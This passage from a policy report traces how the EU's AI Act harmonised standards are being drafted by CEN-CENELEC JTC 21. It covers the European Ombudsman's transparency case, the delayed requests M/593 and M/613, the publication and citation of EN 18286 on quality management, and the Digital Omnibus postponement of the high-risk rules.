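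### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the content of standards, or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. She found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

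In its reply, the Commission retreated somewhat from that statement. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards organisations.

Anjinho welcomed the reply but was not satisfied with its answer on secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided in its 2024 judgment whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. This corrected both sides, since each had treated the judgment as supporting its own view of the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

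The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and that its review of finished standards was a meaningful check on their substance. She also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

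The decision clearly favours the Commission on the formal complaint, but it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or open, because the Ombudsman examines EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do this. Her office led with this part of the outcome in a notice two days later, headed *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

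The suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it has some leverage to act on them. Its standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups to take part. The Commission could ask them to include and publish a breakdown of experts by type of employer, with a response rate. This would do much to settle whether industry still has a majority, without revealing draft text or experts' names.

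## The AI Act standardisation request and what has been delivered

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in 2023 and again in 2025, and they missed both deadlines. By late October 2026, only one of the ten subjects on the Commission's list had a finished harmonised standard.

### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission issued its original request, M/593 or C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023. The deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had to report on progress every six months. The AI Act was still a proposal, so JTC 21's experts had to write technical detail for legal requirements that might change.

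In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. Nine months later, the European Commission replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613 or C(2025)3871. The new request keeps the same ten subjects, aligns them with the final text of the Act and moves the deadline to 31 August 2025.

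CEN and CENELEC had no realistic chance of meeting this deadline. It fell ten weeks after the decision, but a public enquiry alone takes 12 weeks, and the quality management draft, which was ahead of the others, went out for enquiry only that autumn. The decision also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so they could submit it about a week before the deadline. Officials had probably settled the dates long before the Commission adopted the decision.

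M/613 also shortened the reporting interval to three months. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission still described the reports as six-monthly, but the decision is the more reliable source. The request expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission may need to extend this one or issue another for drafts unfinished by then.

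The decision covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15), providers' obligation to have a quality management system (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). It does not request a separate standard for technical documentation (Article 11), which CEN and CENELEC must cover in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The Commission also set conditions on the standards' content. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". All of them must take account of small firms' costs and use a common set of terms, which was also a goal of the business plan. Some of the conditions settle questions that experts could have debated at length. For example, "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy is only one way to measure it. If 95%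 of Halden Recruit's applicants are unsuitable, software that rejected everyone would have 95% statistical accuracy but be useless for recruitment.

### Ten subjects and their standards

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, is the newest catalogue with titles and numbers. In July 2026 it listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was still the only finished harmonised standard on 21 October. The table uses the drafts' titles and scopes to match them to subjects.

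| Subject requested | Article of the Act | Main document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Record keeping (logging) | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
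| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | No separate draft listed | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | National draft edition dated 1 July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The cybersecurity standard seems to be next. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a sales catalogue entry, lists a Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026. The Slovenian edition of the quality management draft was dated in the middle of that draft's public enquiry, so the cybersecurity draft had probably also reached public enquiry by the summer.

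Robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working properly despite errors or unexpected conditions, is the hardest requirement to match to a standard. In November 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 that number referred to a transparency draft, and the Luxembourg sheet listed no replacement for robustness. The sheet names only 17 of the 35 documents in development, so a robustness draft may well exist, but companies cannot tell from the catalogue which standard will cover the requirement. The same is true of accuracy in software that does not analyse images.

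The total of 18 published documents overstates how much of the Commission's request has been delivered. The sheet names five of them. One is EN 18286. Three are technical reports, which cannot give a presumption of conformity, and the other is a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject the Commission had not requested.

### Why JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

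Quality management was a good test of the business plan's preference for international work. Companies were already using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on the management of AI, so adopting it as a European standard could have saved years.

The European Commission assessed the standard against Article 17 and concluded that it was unsuitable. It found that the two management systems had different overall objectives and differed on whether to address risks to the organisation or to the public. The 2025 request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

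Adopting the text with a few European changes would probably not have worked, because the definition of "risk" determines what a company looks for, what it measures and when it has done enough. Changing the definition would mean changing much of what follows from it. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. At Halden, such a system would specify who may approve a change to the ranking model, which checks are required before a release, and how the company follows up problems that customers report.

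The Commission has since turned this finding into a general rule. Under the 2025 request, harmonised standards should be based on international standards only if those can be made compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, and with EU values. Whoever wants to adopt an international standard therefore has to show that it meets this condition. JTC 21's plan had started from international texts and treated European drafting as the exception.

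The committee had been moving in this direction itself. In 2024 it refused to develop two of its key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

International work is still useful for narrower technical subjects. The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists several ISO-led projects, including one on logging, one on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and one on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. The last, a parallel project, would also produce a European standard. A method for measuring error rates can be the same in different jurisdictions, which makes it much easier to share than a standard whose central concept comes from a particular law.

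### How EN 18286 got its legal effect

Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because approval, publication and citation are separate events. Working Group 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal approval vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC said in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that they expected citation later that year.

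Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the quality management standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act. Parliament's researchers give October as the month of publication, but only the reference in the Official Journal was published then.

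In the 2025 request, the Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Before relying on EN 18286, Halden should therefore check the citing decision and the annex to the standard to see exactly what legal benefit the standard gives. Halden will in any case need other standards, or its own evidence, to show that the ranking software itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

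### Why the drafts ran late

Much of the delay came from the short deadline, which the committee would probably have missed even if it had made no mistakes. The 2023 request allowed 23 months, but the business plan had estimated three to five years for a European Standard. EN 18286 came out 38 months after the request, 15 months late but near the fast end of that range.

The experts also had only about nine months to work with the final Act, from its publication on 12 July 2024 to the April 2025 deadline. Their earlier work on the proposal was still useful, but they could not settle how a clause matched a legal requirement until the requirement had its final wording.

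In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, the Commission reviewed all the draft standards. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, took part. They used the checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for assessing finished standards. Under that checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and a standard must not reinterpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. Requirements should also concern the product and its design, not the competence or resources of the company.

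The European Commission reported three main problems: the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. It did not publish examples of the first problem, but the checklist suggests how too little detail could cause trouble. If a clause only required Halden to "test appropriately for bias", two testers could examine the same software and disagree.

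If experts have not agreed what belongs in which standard, they may have to move or rewrite whole clauses. The history of prEN 18229 suggests that this reorganisation went on for a long time. In November 2025, nine months after the review, its part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July 2026, each topic had its own part. The new division may be easier to use, but the committee was still rearranging its documents after both deadlines had passed.

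JTC 21 had also taken on much other work. Its draft on AI ethicists went out for public enquiry on 18 September 2025, before Working Group 2 had agreed on the quality management text. Different experts may have written the two documents, so the timing does not prove that one delayed the other. But the Technical Boards stopped new side projects twelve days after the enquiry began, so they evidently considered such projects a problem.

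### The exceptional measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, in the first of two rounds of action, the Boards postponed the registration of any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. The Boards accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a real market need.

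At their joint meeting of 14 to 16 October, they changed the procedure for the requested standards themselves, with the aim of having them available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC described a route with these steps:

1. A small drafting group, made up of experts already active in JTC 21, finalises six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
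3. The draft goes to the normal public enquiry, open to all national members and stakeholders.
4. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a formal vote.
5. JTC 21 starts on the next version immediately after publication and deals with the enquiry comments there.

Some working group experts objected. The newsletter does not include their arguments, but experts who had been writing a standard by consensus would now only comment on a text that a smaller group had finished. The committee's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan to take account of the concerns.

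CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the Commission's side and the four recognised stakeholder organisations. They said they had a duty to balance speed with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus, and that the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

This is a fair defence of the drafting group, since someone has to produce a coherent text and large meetings do that slowly. It is a less convincing defence of the lack of a vote, because companies may have built their systems around a weak clause by the time the next edition corrects it. A two-stage process would be easier to defend if CEN and CENELEC had promised a date for the second edition.

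The one success so far, EN 18286, is also hard to credit to the measures. Working Group 2 agreed on it on the day the Boards' meeting began, and it apparently still went through a formal vote. The six delayed drafts are a better test of the measures. Late in 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* said that the risk management draft should "follow soon" into public enquiry, with the remaining standards to be published shortly afterwards. In October 2026 the risk management draft was still in development. An enquiry takes 12 weeks, so any draft that had not entered one by early October cannot meet the end-of-year target.

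### The EU postpones the high-risk rules

The missing standards were one reason the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. It moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the text on the AI-risk non-profit's website, gives 27 July as the date the amendment entered into force, six days before the old rules would have started to apply to Halden.

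According to the European Parliament, the lack of standards was one reason for the postponement, and the amendment also addressed other difficulties, including delays in setting up national authorities. The EU could legally have kept the old date because harmonised standards are voluntary, but small companies would have struggled without them. The postponement means that job applicants wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. It also creates an incentive for slow drafting, because companies that want to put off the high-risk rules can gain from it.

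The new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took exactly a year to go from agreement in the working group to citation. At that pace, a working group would have to agree on a draft by early December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the recruitment rules apply. Skipping the formal vote should save some weeks, but companies also need time to read a standard and change their systems.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it draws up itself and that can also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power for the time being. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, because it does not want to discard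 years of work by JTC 21. But guidance carries no presumption of conformity, and waiting to judge the finished standards is a poor plan if the main danger is that they will not arrive in time.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable practical tool. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard would.

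In October 2026 the Commission also proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. It wants to cut the average time for drafting a standard from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the proposal partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and to a system that has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, especially software. The proposal includes a Chief Standardisation Officer, a centre of excellence, new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and a larger role for common specifications. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the reform.

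Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first set of AI standards. Even the four-year target, counted from the request of May 2023, would have set delivery for May 2027, two years after the Commission's deadline.
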